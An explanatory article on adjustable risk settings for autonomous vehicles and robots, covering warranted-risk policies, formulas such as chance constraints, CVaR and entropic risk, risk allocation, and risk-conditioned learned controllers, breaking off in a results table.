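# Adjustable Risk Settings for Autonomous Systems and the Rules That Depend on Context

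## What a risk setting is and why anyone would want to change it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person controlling each move, such as a driverless car, a delivery drone, or a software agent that books travel. A risk setting is a parameter that determines how much risk the system accepts for a given gain. A person or program can change it while the system is running.

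A supply vehicle can take either of two roads to an outpost. One crosses open ground under enemy observation and takes twenty minutes, and the other goes behind a ridge and takes two hours. If the vehicle is carrying batteries and drinking water that nobody needs before tomorrow, it should go behind the ridge. If it is fetching someone who is bleeding, two hours may be too long, and the exposed road becomes the better choice. That road is equally dangerous on both trips, but a delay does far more harm on the second. A vehicle with one fixed tolerance for danger will choose the wrong road on one of these trips.

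Such trips are common. Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that Ukrainian ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 frontline missions in 2026 by 20 August. In one brigade, roughly 19 in 20 robot tasks are logistics or evacuation. In March 2026, commanders near Pokrovsk judged a route too heavily mined and exposed for a conventional vehicle, so they sent a robot about 12 kilometres each way to bring back a casualty. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications, but the wounded soldier survived. In another case, Ukrainian forces lost six robots trying to reach one soldier before a seventh brought him back.

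In those cases, a person decided whether to risk sending the robot. But some of these vehicles now drive themselves. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (2026) describes a ground robot that covered almost 20 kilometres with no one steering, on a route that troops had scanned beforehand. Once a machine also picks its own path, someone has to tell it how much danger to accept for a load of water and how much for a casualty.

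Organisations that send people into danger already write this down. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Air Operations Manual* has a policy of "warranted risk", which ties what a crew may put at stake to the purpose of the flight:

| Purpose of the flight | What the crew may risk |
|---|---|
| Defence of the United States | Damage to the aircraft, or sacrifice of aircraft and crew |
| Saving a life | Damage that leaves the aircraft unrecoverable, but not probable loss of the crew |
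| Relieving intense pain or suffering | Damage, if the crew can reasonably expect to recover the aircraft |
| Saving property | Damage, if the property is unquestionably worth more than the damage would cost and the crew fully expects to recover the aircraft |
| Routine law enforcement | No probable damage |
| Logistics with little or no urgency | Nothing beyond the hazards of routine training flights |

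The U.S. Coast Guard allows the top risk level for a rescue only if the mission has a reasonable chance of success and there is no suitable alternative. Some flights move up a level only after a formal step. For example, a mission to use force from the air against a vessel that refuses to comply may warrant damage to the aircraft, but only once the crew has a "Statement of No Objection". A robot's risk setting similarly needs a permitted range, the limits within which an operator may move it. The Coast Guard's *Risk Management (RM)* (2018) requires crews to assess risk before they set out and to update the assessment whenever conditions change.

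### The working vocabulary

The operator is the person responsible for directing the system while it is in use. The supply vehicle's operator is a dispatcher or commander, who may be many kilometres away and may be watching several vehicles.

The control policy is the function that maps what the system observes, such as camera images, a map and a fuel reading, to what it does, such as steering and changing speed. Engineers usually shape a control policy with an objective and some constraints. An objective is a quantity the system should maximize or minimize, such as travel time. A constraint is a limit the system must respect even when breaking it would improve the objective, such as staying off a particular bridge. Risk can be part of the objective, where the system weighs it against speed, or a constraint that caps the chance of failure.

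A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check a system against. One example is "Stay below 30 kilometres per hour within 50 metres of a pedestrian." "Deliver the supplies safely" is too vague to be a specification, because two honest inspectors could watch the same trip and disagree about whether the vehicle complied.

Context means the circumstances that affect what the system should do: its location, the time, the phase of its mission and who is nearby.

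### Goal, autonomy and risk

An operator who wants the vehicle to behave differently can change the goal, the degree of autonomy or the risk setting. People easily mix these up, partly because one control panel may offer all three.

The risk setting determines how much danger the system will accept to reach its goal. Changing it does not change the goal, which is where the vehicle is sent and why, or the degree of autonomy, which is how much the machine decides alone. *Negotiating Control* (Bakirtzis, Chiou and Theodorou, 2024) describes "variable autonomy", in which the operator moves between full remote control and full machine control depending on the context and how uncertain the situation is.

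A vehicle with less autonomy can take more risk than one with more. At the fork, a vehicle with little autonomy stops and waits for the dispatcher, who may well send it down the exposed road, while a fully autonomous vehicle with a low risk setting always goes behind the ridge without human input. Taking manual control can also add danger because, as Bakirtzis and colleagues note, operators often have inaccurate mental models of their robots and struggle to keep their attention on a machine that mostly runs itself.

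A worked example from MIT Lincoln Laboratory includes all three adjustments. In *Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels*, Bush and Wang (2017) imagine a relief team that must collect a patient after an earthquake and reach a hospital within an hour. The team would also like to drop supplies at a shelter on the way, but the shelter is across a river and the bridges may be damaged. The operators have capped the risk to the patient transport at 5%. While the team is loading the patient, aerial scouts report that only one bridge is passable and that the roads from it to the shelter pose a 10% risk to the patient.

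The operators can accept the extra risk by raising the risk setting. Or they can reorder the goals, going to the hospital first and the shelter later, but that means a longer drive over damaged roads in the dark. Software monitors the plan and can ask for human intervention when any part of the mission might exceed the operators' threshold. In this design, the risk setting therefore partly determines how much the machine does on its own, because a stricter threshold leads to more interruptions.

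In the example, someone on the team may also be able to treat the patient on the way, which would extend the deadline. The planner then finds a route that includes the shelter at a 6% risk to the mission as a whole, because the situation has improved and without anyone changing a setting. The scouts also help by replacing a guess about a bridge with an observation. Better information is often worth looking for before accepting more risk. The whole example is illustrative and isn't based on an experiment. Bush and Wang had built the planner for the scouts, but were still designing the parts that would handle the thresholds and the operator.

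### Why adjustable risk sits badly with determinism

The Computing Community Consortium, a US computing-research body, held a series of workshops on how to justify trust in autonomous systems. More than 100 researchers contributed, according to the consortium's *Assured Autonomy Workshop Report Released* (2020). The report, *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), sets out two requirements that are in tension.

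One requirement is determinism, which Topcu and colleagues define as performing the same action at a given state no matter the context. They want it because it helps engineers trace the root cause of a failure. If the supply vehicle drives into a ditch and its software is deterministic, engineers can load the recorded state, rerun the software and watch it make the same choice. If the rerun comes out differently, they have much less evidence of the cause. In the next sentence, Topcu and colleagues add the other requirement, that some circumstances may call for "calculated and adjustable risks for higher performance".

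Read literally, these conflict. A vehicle with a risk setting can go left at a fork on Monday and right at the same fork on Tuesday, with the same sensor readings, because a dispatcher changed the setting in between. Topcu and colleagues don't resolve the conflict, but most of it goes away if engineers count the setting as part of the state. The same readings and the same setting then produce the same action, and an investigator can still replay an accident. This requires a better log, one that records the value of the setting at every moment and the name of whoever changed it.

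This fix leaves some problems unsolved. The system behaves differently at each setting, so someone has to test them all. Topcu and colleagues stress that evidence of safety is useful only in the context it was gathered for, so a year of good results at a cautious setting is weak evidence that a bold one is safe. They also want users to understand a system's decisions well enough to judge when to override it. An operator who learned how the vehicle behaves on quiet days may misjudge it on an urgent one, and a pedestrian at the roadside cannot see the setting.

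The report gives no example of a circumstance that calls for adjustable risk, though its section on space comes close. A proposed lander on Europa, an icy moon of Jupiter, would survive for only about 20 days and would waste much of that time if it waited for instructions from Earth after every anomaly. Topcu and colleagues use the case to argue for onboard decision-making, but it also shows that a mission can lose results by being cautious.

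### Safety against permissiveness

The consortium's first workshop, in October 2019, had examined the drawbacks of caution in more detail. *Panel Summaries and Notes*, by Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, records the computer scientist Lenore Zuck's point that a system that does nothing satisfies the safety problem. Computer scientists often define safety as the absence of bad events, and a parked vehicle causes none. The safety engineer Philip Koopman had seen autonomous systems with a very reliable shutdown box, which kept the machine from running over a bystander but was not so good for completing the mission.

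Koopman distinguished safety from permissiveness. Safety means that no loss event occurs. Permissiveness is the size of the space of actions open to the system within which its designers can still guarantee that nothing bad happens. Designers want that space to be as large as possible because a machine with more options finishes more missions, but a larger space also makes losses more likely.

Enlarging the space can add risk even when the guarantee is supposed to hold everywhere inside it. This is probably because every guarantee rests on assumptions about brakes, sensors and other people's behaviour, and a larger space includes situations closer to where those assumptions fail. If the map is off by 200 metres, a rule that keeps the supply vehicle 500 metres from any known firing position still protects it, but a rule that lets it pass at 100 metres does not. Raising the risk setting is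 one way to enlarge the space. It makes the exposed road available, though the vehicle may still take the other one.

How much speed a machine must give up to lower its risk depends on what information it has. At the same workshop, Todd Humphreys, who works on navigation security, guessed that self-driving cars must become between 100 and 1,000 times as reliable as human drivers. To keep risk that low, Humphreys argued, a car must either drive uncomfortably slowly, below about 25 miles per hour, or share sensor data with other vehicles to remove its blind spots. The slogan was "cooperate, crawl, or crash". A car that can see round the bus through another car's camera can go faster at the same risk.

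The parked vehicle is also less safe than it looks under the definition, because it causes no loss but leaves the casualty at the outpost bleeding. Humphrey and colleagues make the same point about medicine. They cite an estimate of 210,000 to 440,000 deaths a year from preventable errors and suggest that wider use of autonomous systems could greatly reduce the toll. The anaesthetist Julian Goldman, who presented the figure, called the data very soft. The argument doesn't depend on the exact number, because counting only the harm a machine does, and not the harm it could have prevented, will always favour leaving it switched off.

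Who suffers the loss also matters, and a risk setting shown as a single number can hide this. Signe Redfield of the US Naval Research Laboratory told the workshop that "safety" can refer to the robot, its operator, the environment or a bystander, and that research has mostly focused on protecting the robot and the person it directly serves. A commander who sacrifices six robots to save a soldier is risking equipment, whereas a delivery firm that speeds up its vans puts some of the risk on third parties who neither operate the system nor agreed to the setting.

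Accepting more risk does not settle what a machine may do. Under the Coast Guard's air manual, a crew may risk everything in national defence, but rules of engagement, the orders on when and against whom a unit may use force, take precedence in all cases. At the 2019 workshop, Brian Sadler of the Army Research Laboratory said that a robot's constraints might change over time and that it might operate under different rules of engagement. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn showed a video of a self-driving car in Singapore that had to break traffic rules to get past badly parked vehicles, and asked for a ranking among rules for cases where a machine cannot satisfy all of them. Anyone who fields such a system therefore has to decide how much risk it should accept and how an operator may change that amount. They also have to state which rules hold in which circumstances, precisely enough for a machine to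 follow and an engineer to check.

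## Ways to state a risk tolerance in numbers

To follow an instruction such as "accept more risk," the planner, the software that compares possible routes and picks one, needs a formula containing a number that the operator can change. Engineers use several such formulas, and they can lead to different routes on the same map.

Suppose the supply vehicle has three routes to the outpost, and the dispatcher counts losing the vehicle and its load as equal to 600 extra minutes of travel.

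| Route | Travel time | Chance of loss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | 2% | 10 + 0.02 × 600 = 22 minutes |
| B | 14 minutes | 0.3% | 14 + 0.003 × 600 = 15.8 minutes |
| C | 25 minutes | 0.01% | 25 + 0.0001 × 600 = 25.06 minutes |

### A price on loss

The simplest formula is a weighted sum. If T is the travel time and p is the probability of loss, the planner picks the route with the smallest value of

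T + λp

where λ (lambda) is the price of a loss in minutes. With λ = 600 this is the expected cost in the table, so the planner picks B. Such a planner is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters to its choice. A 2% chance of losing 600 minutes is exactly as bad as a certain delay of 12 minutes.

The operator lowers λ to make the planner accept more risk. Routes A and B tie when 10 + 0.02λ = 14 + 0.003λ, which gives λ ≈ 235. Routes B and C tie at λ ≈ 3,793. The planner therefore picks A when λ is below 235, C when it is above 3,793, and B in between.

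Choosing λ is hard. A scientist who sends out a robot submarine would have to say how much seabed survey one submarine is worth. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, use this case to argue that the value chosen is often arbitrary in practice.

A penalty for losing the vehicle also does not limit the risk. If new mines along route B raise its chance of loss from 0.3% to 1%, B's total rises to 14 + 6 = 20 minutes. That is still the lowest of the three routes, so the planner keeps sending the vehicle that way at more than three times the risk. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) point out more generally, in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, that a large penalty for failure cannot guarantee any bound on how likely failure is.

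A weighted sum can also skip a sensible compromise, however finely the operator adjusts λ. If B took 23 minutes instead of 14, the planner would pick A when λ was below about 754 and C when it was above that, but never B. Yet B would still be the sensible choice for an operator who can't tolerate a 2% risk and would like to save two minutes over C.

### A cap on the probability

The main alternative is a chance constraint, a requirement that the probability of a named failure stay below a chosen bound. The planner then solves this problem:

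minimize T, subject to P(loss) ≤ Δ

Here Δ (delta) is the risk setting. Ono and colleagues explain why a planner needs this kind of bound. The fastest path usually runs along the edge of a forbidden area, such as a no-fly zone, so a small gust can push an aircraft into it. A wider margin makes that less likely but lengthens the path, and no margin eliminates the risk if gusts can be arbitrarily strong. The user therefore has to accept some risk and should be able to specify how much.

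The planner picks route A when Δ is at least 2%, B when Δ is at least 0.3% but less than 2%, and C when Δ is at least 0.01% but less than 0.3%. When Δ is below 0.01%, no route qualifies, and the planner has to report that it has no plan.

The dispatcher no longer needs to put a price on the vehicle, and the mines on route B now affect the choice of route. With Δ at 0.5%, the planner switches to C as soon as the estimated risk of B rises to 1%. But the planner gives no weight to risk below the cap. At Δ = 2%, it accepts nearly seven times the risk of B to save four minutes, and would do so even to save four seconds. A chance constraint also ignores how bad a failure is, so if "failure" means any collision, a scraped bumper counts as much as a burnt-out truck.

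### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account. It is the average outcome over the worst fraction α (alpha) of cases, so a smaller α means more caution. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, a survey of the field, give the standard definition for an uncertain cost Z:

CVaR(Z, α) = the minimum over s of [ s + E(max(Z − s, 0)) / α ]

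E stands for the average. The minimizing value of s is the value at risk (VaR), roughly the cost that only a fraction α of trips exceed.

For the three routes the formula reduces to something simpler. Take route B at α = 10%. The worst 10% of trips consist of the 0.3% that end in a loss, at 614 minutes each, and another 9.7% that are ordinary 14-minute trips. Their average is (0.003 × 614 + 0.097 × 14) / 0.1 = 32 minutes. In general, as long as α is at least as large as p, the result is

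T + (600/α)p

This is the same weighted sum, with the penalty for a loss raised from 600 to 600/α. At α = 100%, the penalty is 600 and the planner is risk-neutral, so it picks B. It switches to C when α falls below about 16%, which raises the penalty above 3,793. It never picks A, because it would do so only if the penalty were below 235, and the penalty is always at least 600.

When α is below about 0.01%, the worst cases on every route are almost all losses, and the formula scores the routes at about 610, 614 and 625 minutes. The planner then picks A, so the most cautious setting produces the riskiest plan. This happens because the formula treats the loss as unavoidable, which leaves only time to save. Any permitted range for α therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

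VaR on its own is a poor substitute. At α = 5%, the VaR of route A is just 10 minutes, because only 2% of trips end in a loss and VaR doesn't measure how bad the worst 5% are. A planner that minimized VaR would pick A without accounting for the danger. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), which applies risk measures to rules that designers rank instead of weighting, notes that VaR misses this kind of risk when costs have a long tail. A chance constraint has the same weakness, since it amounts to a limit on VaR.

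The VaR of several trips together can also exceed the sum of their individual VaRs. Over three trips on route A, the chance of at least one loss is 5.9%, which is above the 5% cut-off, so their combined VaR is 630 minutes even though each trip alone has a VaR of 10. A good risk measure should rule this out. Wang and Chapman list this requirement among four properties that define a "coherent" measure, and CVaR has all four. Robotics borrowed these ideas from finance fairly late. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) wrote that roboticists had paid little attention to what makes a risk measure good, and proposed axioms for one.

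Researchers define α in different ways. In Wang and Chapman's survey and in *RCSP* (2026), which describes a planner for robots moving among people and other obstacles, α is the size of the tail. In *DR2-MPPI* (2026), which describes another obstacle-avoiding planner, α is the confidence level and the tail is 1 − α. An engineer who enters 0.05 into a planner that uses the second definition, meaning the worst 5% of cases, gets the average of the worst 95%. In the three-route example, that mistake changes the choice from C to B.

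### Entropic risk

Entropic risk replaces the sharp cut-off at α with a smooth exaggeration of bad outcomes. For a cost Z it is

(1/β) ln E(e^(βZ))

where a larger positive β (beta) makes high costs weigh more. Patton, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2021), in *RAPTOR*, a planning method that uses this measure, give the usual reading: for small β it is close to the average plus β/2 times the variance. They write it for rewards, which reverses the sign, so in their version a cautious planner has a negative β.

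In the example, a planner using entropic risk picks B near β = 0 and switches to C at about β = 0.005 per minute. The variance approximation puts the switch at about 0.018, more than three times the correct value, because variance understates a rare, very large loss.

The main advantage of entropic risk is that it takes less computing time than CVaR. A planner can minimize entropic risk one step at a time from the vehicle's current state, whereas exact CVaR planning generally has to keep track of what has happened so far. Wang and Chapman report earlier simulations of a stormwater system, using code they hadn't tuned for speed, in which entropic risk took 10 minutes on 30 cores and CVaR took 136 hours. The main drawback is that a setting such as β = 0.005 means very little to an operator, whereas a dispatcher can understand and dispute a CVaR instruction such as "plan for the worst 5% of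 trips."

### One instruction, different plans

Here are the settings at which each formula selects each route, leaving out extremely small α and extremely large β:

| Formula | Route C | Route B | Route A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | λ above 3,793 | λ from 235 to 3,793 | λ below 235 |
| Chance constraint | Δ from 0.01% to under 0.3% | Δ from 0.3% to under 2% | Δ of 2% or more |
| CVaR, loss = 600 | α below 16% | α above 16% | never |
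| Entropic risk, loss = 600 | β above 0.005 | β from −0.004 to 0.005 | β below −0.004 |

If a dispatcher tells three vehicles on route C, each using a different one of the first three formulas, to accept as much risk as their settings allow, the first two take A and the third takes B. A large change to a setting can also have no effect, while a small further change has a large effect. Raising Δ from 0.3% to 1.9% changes nothing, but raising it from 1.9% to 2% increases the chance of loss from 0.3% to 2%.

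Recent planners often mix the formulas. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) offers a chance constraint and CVaR as two ways to write the same safety requirement. *RCSP* maximizes average progress minus λ times the CVaR of the danger, so it has two numbers that affect caution. *DR2-MPPI* has three: α, a threshold for CVaR, and a penalty that applies only above the threshold. The operator's dial could set any of these numbers, and each would feel different to use. The control panel's designer has to choose one, fix the others, and train operators on what the dial does. α is an obvious candidate because some learned controllers take it directly as an input.

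### A bound needs a unit

A risk bound of 1% means little unless it specifies what it applies to, such as a single trip or a series of trips. If a vehicle has a 1% chance of loss on each trip and the trips are independent, the chance of losing it within 100 trips is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

A dispatcher who sets the risk to 1% could mean 1% per trip or 1% for a whole series of trips, and the choice can change the route. With a limit of 1% per trip, the planner picks B, and the chance of at least one loss over 100 trips is about 26%. If the 1% covers all 100 trips, the risk per trip can be only about 0.01%, and only C qualifies.

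The same problem arises within a trip. Planners divide time into short steps, and many bound the risk at each step because that is easier to compute. Ono and Williams object that an operator wants to limit the probability of losing the vehicle over the whole mission. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Ho and colleagues, 2026) and *Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, 2026) still present planners whose collision bound holds separately at each step. One test problem in *Learn-To-Propagate* needs about 90 steps. At that length, a bound of 0.1% per step would guarantee only that the total risk is below 9%. The true figure may be much lower, since a vehicle that is safely clear of a wall at one step is usually clear at the next.

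### Spending the allowance where it helps

If the bound covers the whole mission, the planner has to divide it among the steps. Ono and Williams call this risk allocation. It rests on the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. So if step 1 has an allowance of δ₁, step 2 has δ₂ and so on, the mission stays within Δ as long as

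δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ Δ

Ono and Williams explain the benefit with a racing car whose driver wants to keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1%. The driver does better to vary the margin than to keep it the same everywhere, cutting close at the corner, where this shortens the path, and staying well clear on the straight, where driving near the wall gains nothing.

The supply vehicle can do the same. Suppose it must drive out and back, with the same three routes each way, and the bound for the round trip is 2.3%. An equal split gives each leg 1.15%, so the planner picks B twice and the trip takes 28 minutes. But B uses only 0.3%, which leaves 0.85 percentage points unused on each leg. If the planner moves the return leg's unused share to the outward leg, that leg can use 2%, so the vehicle can go out on A and return on B. The round trip then takes 24 minutes within the same bound.

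Ono and Williams's algorithm does this automatically. It starts by giving each step an equal share of the risk and computes the best path. Steps where the path stays clear of the safety margin don't use their full share, so the algorithm takes back some of the unused risk. It divides that risk among the steps where the path touches the margin, then plans again. The plan never gets worse between rounds, but the algorithm may not find the best possible split.

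They tested it on a simulated robot submarine that had to stay as close to the seabed as possible for 100 seconds, with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. The simulated seabed was based on survey data from Monterey Bay. They estimated each plan's true risk from 100,000 simulated runs.

| Method | Actual chance of hitting the seabed | Average height score (lower is better) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
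| Older method with a very cautious approximation | below 0.001% | 99.3 | 1.9 seconds |
| Risk allocation | 3.7% | 55.2 | 4.1 seconds |
| Planning against 20 random samples | 8.5% | 51.1 | 481 seconds |

The older method used almost none of the risk it was allowed, so it kept the submarine far higher than necessary. The sampling method exceeded the 5% limit because 20 samples are too few to represent a 5% risk. Risk allocation stayed within the limit but didn't use all of it, partly because the union bound counts a run twice if it would fail at two steps.

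*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) reports the same pattern for a different controller. With equal shares, the true risk was far below the allowance, and reallocation closed most of the gap. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) describes a controller that reallocates risk while the system runs. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies a related idea to cars, with a risk budget for a sliding window of time. Requiring zero risk at every step could leave the car with no permissible action, so the controller can accept some risk at a step, up to a cap that depends on the window's budget.

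### A left turn with a risk bound

*Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner for a car turning left across oncoming traffic without a protected signal. The planner uses an oncoming car's movement to estimate the probability that it intends to keep going and the probability that it intends to slow down and let the turning car pass. At each step, the planner chooses whether to wait or turn. It minimizes expected cost, with waiting assigned a higher cost than turning, subject to a chance constraint that the probability of a near collision within the planning horizon must not exceed Δ.

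They ran 1,000 trials of each planner in a driving simulator. Human drivers had supplied examples of both manoeuvres by steering the oncoming car remotely.

| Planner | Collision-free turns | Average time of those turns |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes both intentions are equally likely | 100% | 9.60 seconds |
| Assumes the other car always yields | 56.8% | 4.80 seconds |
| Turns when the other car brakes hard enough | 82.1% | 8.87 seconds |
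| Estimates intention, Δ = 0.1% | 100% | 8.64 seconds |

A tight bound delays the turn because the car has to watch longer before it is confident enough that the other driver is yielding. As Huang and colleagues loosened the bound, the turns got faster, but the success rate eventually fell. At Δ = 100%, the planner behaved like the one that assumes the other car always yields.

The success rate fell because the planner's estimates were sometimes wrong. It identified the correct manoeuvre in 96.19% of test cases, but most of its mistakes were dangerous ones, in which it classified a car that was driving on as slowing down. Its estimates were rarely both wrong and very confident, so a tight bound filtered out nearly all of these mistakes. A loose bound let the car act on the less confident estimates, where most of the mistakes occurred. How much the success rate drops when a bound is loosened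 therefore depends on how accurate the estimates are at that level of confidence.

In a lane-changing test, raising the risk bound Δ from 0.1% to 1% cut the average time from 24.67 to 23.19 seconds and lowered the success rate from 100% to 99.8%. The 0.2% failure rate is well within the 1% bound, but an operator would want to see the trade-off of two failures in 1,000 for about 1.5 seconds saved before changing the setting.

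Huang and colleagues' simulations assumed perfect sensors, so misread intentions were the main source of error. Their Δ covers one planning horizon, which was only two manoeuvres in the lane-changing test. The planner starts afresh at every step, so the bound is a poor guide to the risk over a whole journey. The 1,000 trials are also too few to confirm a bound of 0.1%, because a planner with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% would get through them without a failure about 37% of the time.

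### When the probabilities are wrong

All four formulas take probabilities as inputs, and a planner gets those from a model. Many planners assume that disturbances such as wind and wheel slip follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, because it makes the math tractable. Gracia and colleagues say that such assumptions rarely hold in practice. A plan that meets a 0.1% chance constraint in the model may therefore have a real failure rate far from 0.1%.

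Measuring the real loss rate is slow when losses are rare. To show with 95% confidence that route C's chance of loss is no higher than 0.01%, the dispatcher would need about 30,000 trips in a row without a loss. Conditions on the route would change long before that, so cautious operators have the least evidence for the very low loss rates that matter most to them.

This objection is serious, but it affects some formulas more than others. If a loss counts as 600 minutes, B remains the best choice until its true chance of loss passes 1.3%, more than four times the estimate. If a planner sets Δ at exactly 0.3%, any underestimate of B's risk means that B exceeds the bound. Both formulas need probabilities only accurate enough to put each route on the correct side of a threshold, and an engineer can check how close the routes are to it.

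The main technical method for handling error in the estimated distribution is distributional robustness, which requires the risk bound to hold for every distribution close to the data. These distributions form the ambiguity set. Recent work mostly measures closeness by Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another.

Suppose the 5% of predicted positions nearest a wall are half a metre from it, and the rest are further away. The predicted chance of collision is zero. If the ambiguity set has a radius of one centimetre, the worst distribution in it moves 2% of the probability into the wall, because 0.02 × 50 centimetres = 1 centimetre. The planner must then treat the chance of collision as 2%. More data shrinks the radius, so the vehicle can pass closer to the wall.

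The guarantee depends on a radius large enough for the Wasserstein set to contain the true distribution. Gracia and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, all earlier planners in their class that used these sets tuned the radius instead of computing one that large. A tuned radius is in effect a second risk setting, which operators probably don't know about. Gracia and colleagues compute the radius from recorded trajectories, for vehicles with fairly simple dynamics. Figueiredo and colleagues extend the approach to vehicles with more complicated dynamics, including a tractor and trailer whose motion a neural network predicts. Their guarantee has two numbers, the collision bound at each step and the confidence, set at 99.99%, that the data were good enough to support that bound.

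In simulation, the planner found a route in all 20 runs on each of five problems. A rival method without a usable guarantee found one in 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the problem. None of the resulting routes led to a collision in 5,000 simulated drives. Other 2026 work makes the formulas above robust. *DR2-MPPI* does this for CVaR, and *U-OBCA* turns a worst-case chance constraint into an equivalent constraint without probabilities.

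The amount of data needed for robustness rises steeply with the number of quantities the planner must track. Gracia and colleagues reduce the amount by learning only the quantities that matter for a given constraint, such as the vehicle's position on the ground. Figueiredo and colleagues list high-dimensional systems and the need for large sets of noise samples as limitations.

More fundamentally, both guarantees hold only if the recorded data come from the same conditions the vehicle will face. They protect against errors from data that include too few windy days, but not against an enemy who mines the road overnight, which may well be the larger risk for a military vehicle.

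### Separate bounds for separate harms

A single Δ or λ lumps together different kinds of loss, such as the vehicle arriving late, breaking down, or hitting someone. A route with a 2% chance of stranding the vehicle in an empty field then looks the same as one with a 2% chance of running into a crowd.

Planners can set a separate bound on the chance of each kind of failure. In an example from Ono and colleagues, a small automated aircraft takes a passenger from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts, and spends a few minutes over a scenic area on the way. The passenger accepts up to a 1% chance of missing the scenic area or the destination, but only a 0.0001% chance, one ten-thousandth as large, of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Figueiredo and colleagues also set separate limits for hitting an obstacle and for missing the goal.

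In a weighted sum, a large enough time saving can always justify slightly more danger to bystanders. Separate bounds prevent this by limiting each harm on its own. An operator in a hurry can relax the limit on the risk of losing the vehicle without changing the limit on the risk of hurting people, and the control panel need not include a setting for the second limit. However, each extra bound rules out some plans, and a strict set may rule out all of them. Someone has to decide in advance which bound to relax in that case, or whether the vehicle stays parked.

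## Changing the setting while the system is running

When a dispatcher raises the risk bound on a planner that searches a map, the planner applies the new bound by searching again. Many robots instead use control policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and gradually comes to favour those that earn more reward. Training for the highest average reward fixes how the policy trades danger against speed, and changing that balance normally requires retraining. A risk-conditioned policy takes the risk setting as an input, so the setting can change between one decision and the next without retraining.

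### How a learned control policy takes a risk setting

The return of an action is the total reward from taking it and carrying on to the end of the trip. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates only the average return of each action, while distributional reinforcement learning estimates how likely each possible return is. Several of the systems below do this with an implicit quantile network (IQN). The network takes the current observation and a fraction between 0 and 1, and outputs each action's return at that point of the distribution. For a fraction of 0.1, this is the return that only the worst 10% of outcomes fall below.

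To act at a given α, the software queries the network at many fractions between 0 and α, averages the outputs for each action, and takes the action with the highest average. This average estimates CVaR, with the bad tail at the low end because the network predicts returns, not costs. *Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (Liu, van Kampen and de Croon, 2022) describes a drone controller that draws 64 fractions for every decision. A new α changes only which fractions the software draws, so it takes effect at the next decision.

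Suppose the network estimates five equally likely returns for each of two actions. Driving fast yields −10, 8, 10, 12 or 15, and driving slowly yields 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6.

| α | Average of the lowest returns, fast | Average of the lowest returns, slow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 | 2 | Slow |
| 40% | −1 | 2.5 | Slow |
| 60% | 2.67 | 3 | Slow |
| 80% | 5 | 3.5 | Fast |
| 100% | 7 | 4 | Fast |

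The choice flips at an α of about 63%.

The estimates are reliable only for behaviour the system has practised. If the vehicle drives fast now, its return depends on how it drives afterwards, which depends on α. Liu and colleagues therefore draw a new α at random between 0 and 100% for each practice flight.

Other designs feed the risk setting into the control policy as an extra input, alongside the camera images and speed readings. This suits robots with too many possible movements to score one by one. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Choi, Dance and colleagues, 2021) describes an early navigation system of this kind, which learned many risk levels at once.

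### Who moves the setting

In the simplest arrangement, a person changes the setting. In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) made the risk setting part of the operator's command to a four-legged robot, along with the desired speed. Their risk measure can favour good outcomes as well as guard against bad ones, so the setting ranges from risk-averse through neutral to risk-seeking.

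They then steered a simulated robot through an obstacle course. At the risk-averse setting, it got down a steep staircase safely on every attempt, but it would not climb a 55 cm barrier or step into an 85 cm pit. At the risk-seeking setting, it attempted all three obstacles. It fell on the stairs in most attempts, usually got over the barrier, and often crashed in the pit. The shortest route included all three, so an operator taking it had to change the setting along the way.

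The setting also determined whether the robot carried out a command at all. An operator who forgets that the robot is in cautious mode could easily mistake its inaction for a fault. Schneider and colleagues suggest using this behaviour to let amateurs steer the robot in risk-averse mode, while keeping the full range for experts.

A fixed schedule sets α for each place or mission phase before departure, for example 20% in the village and 80% on the empty track beyond it. Engineers can test every value in advance, and the operator does not have to remember to change α. But the schedule does not cover conditions its author did not foresee, such as fog on the empty track.

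The third option is for the system to adjust α itself. Liu and colleagues point out that a good pilot is less cautious when cruising in fair weather than when landing in a storm. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* similarly shows that a constant risk level is suboptimal and presents a method that selects a new one at each step.

ART-IQN, the controller that Liu and colleagues built, measures how far the lower half of its estimated returns spreads below the median. It lowers the risk setting α when this spread widens and raises α when the spread narrows, keeping it between 10% and 100%. The adjustments accumulate, so α depends only on how wide the spread is now compared with the start of the flight.

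They tested it on a simulated 27.5-gram drone that senses obstacles with just four laser beams. These are the results over 100 layouts with 12 obstacles each:

| Setting | Reached the goal | Collided | Average flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 10% | 59% | 17% | 18.5 seconds |
| α = 25% | 67% | 25% | 13.2 seconds |
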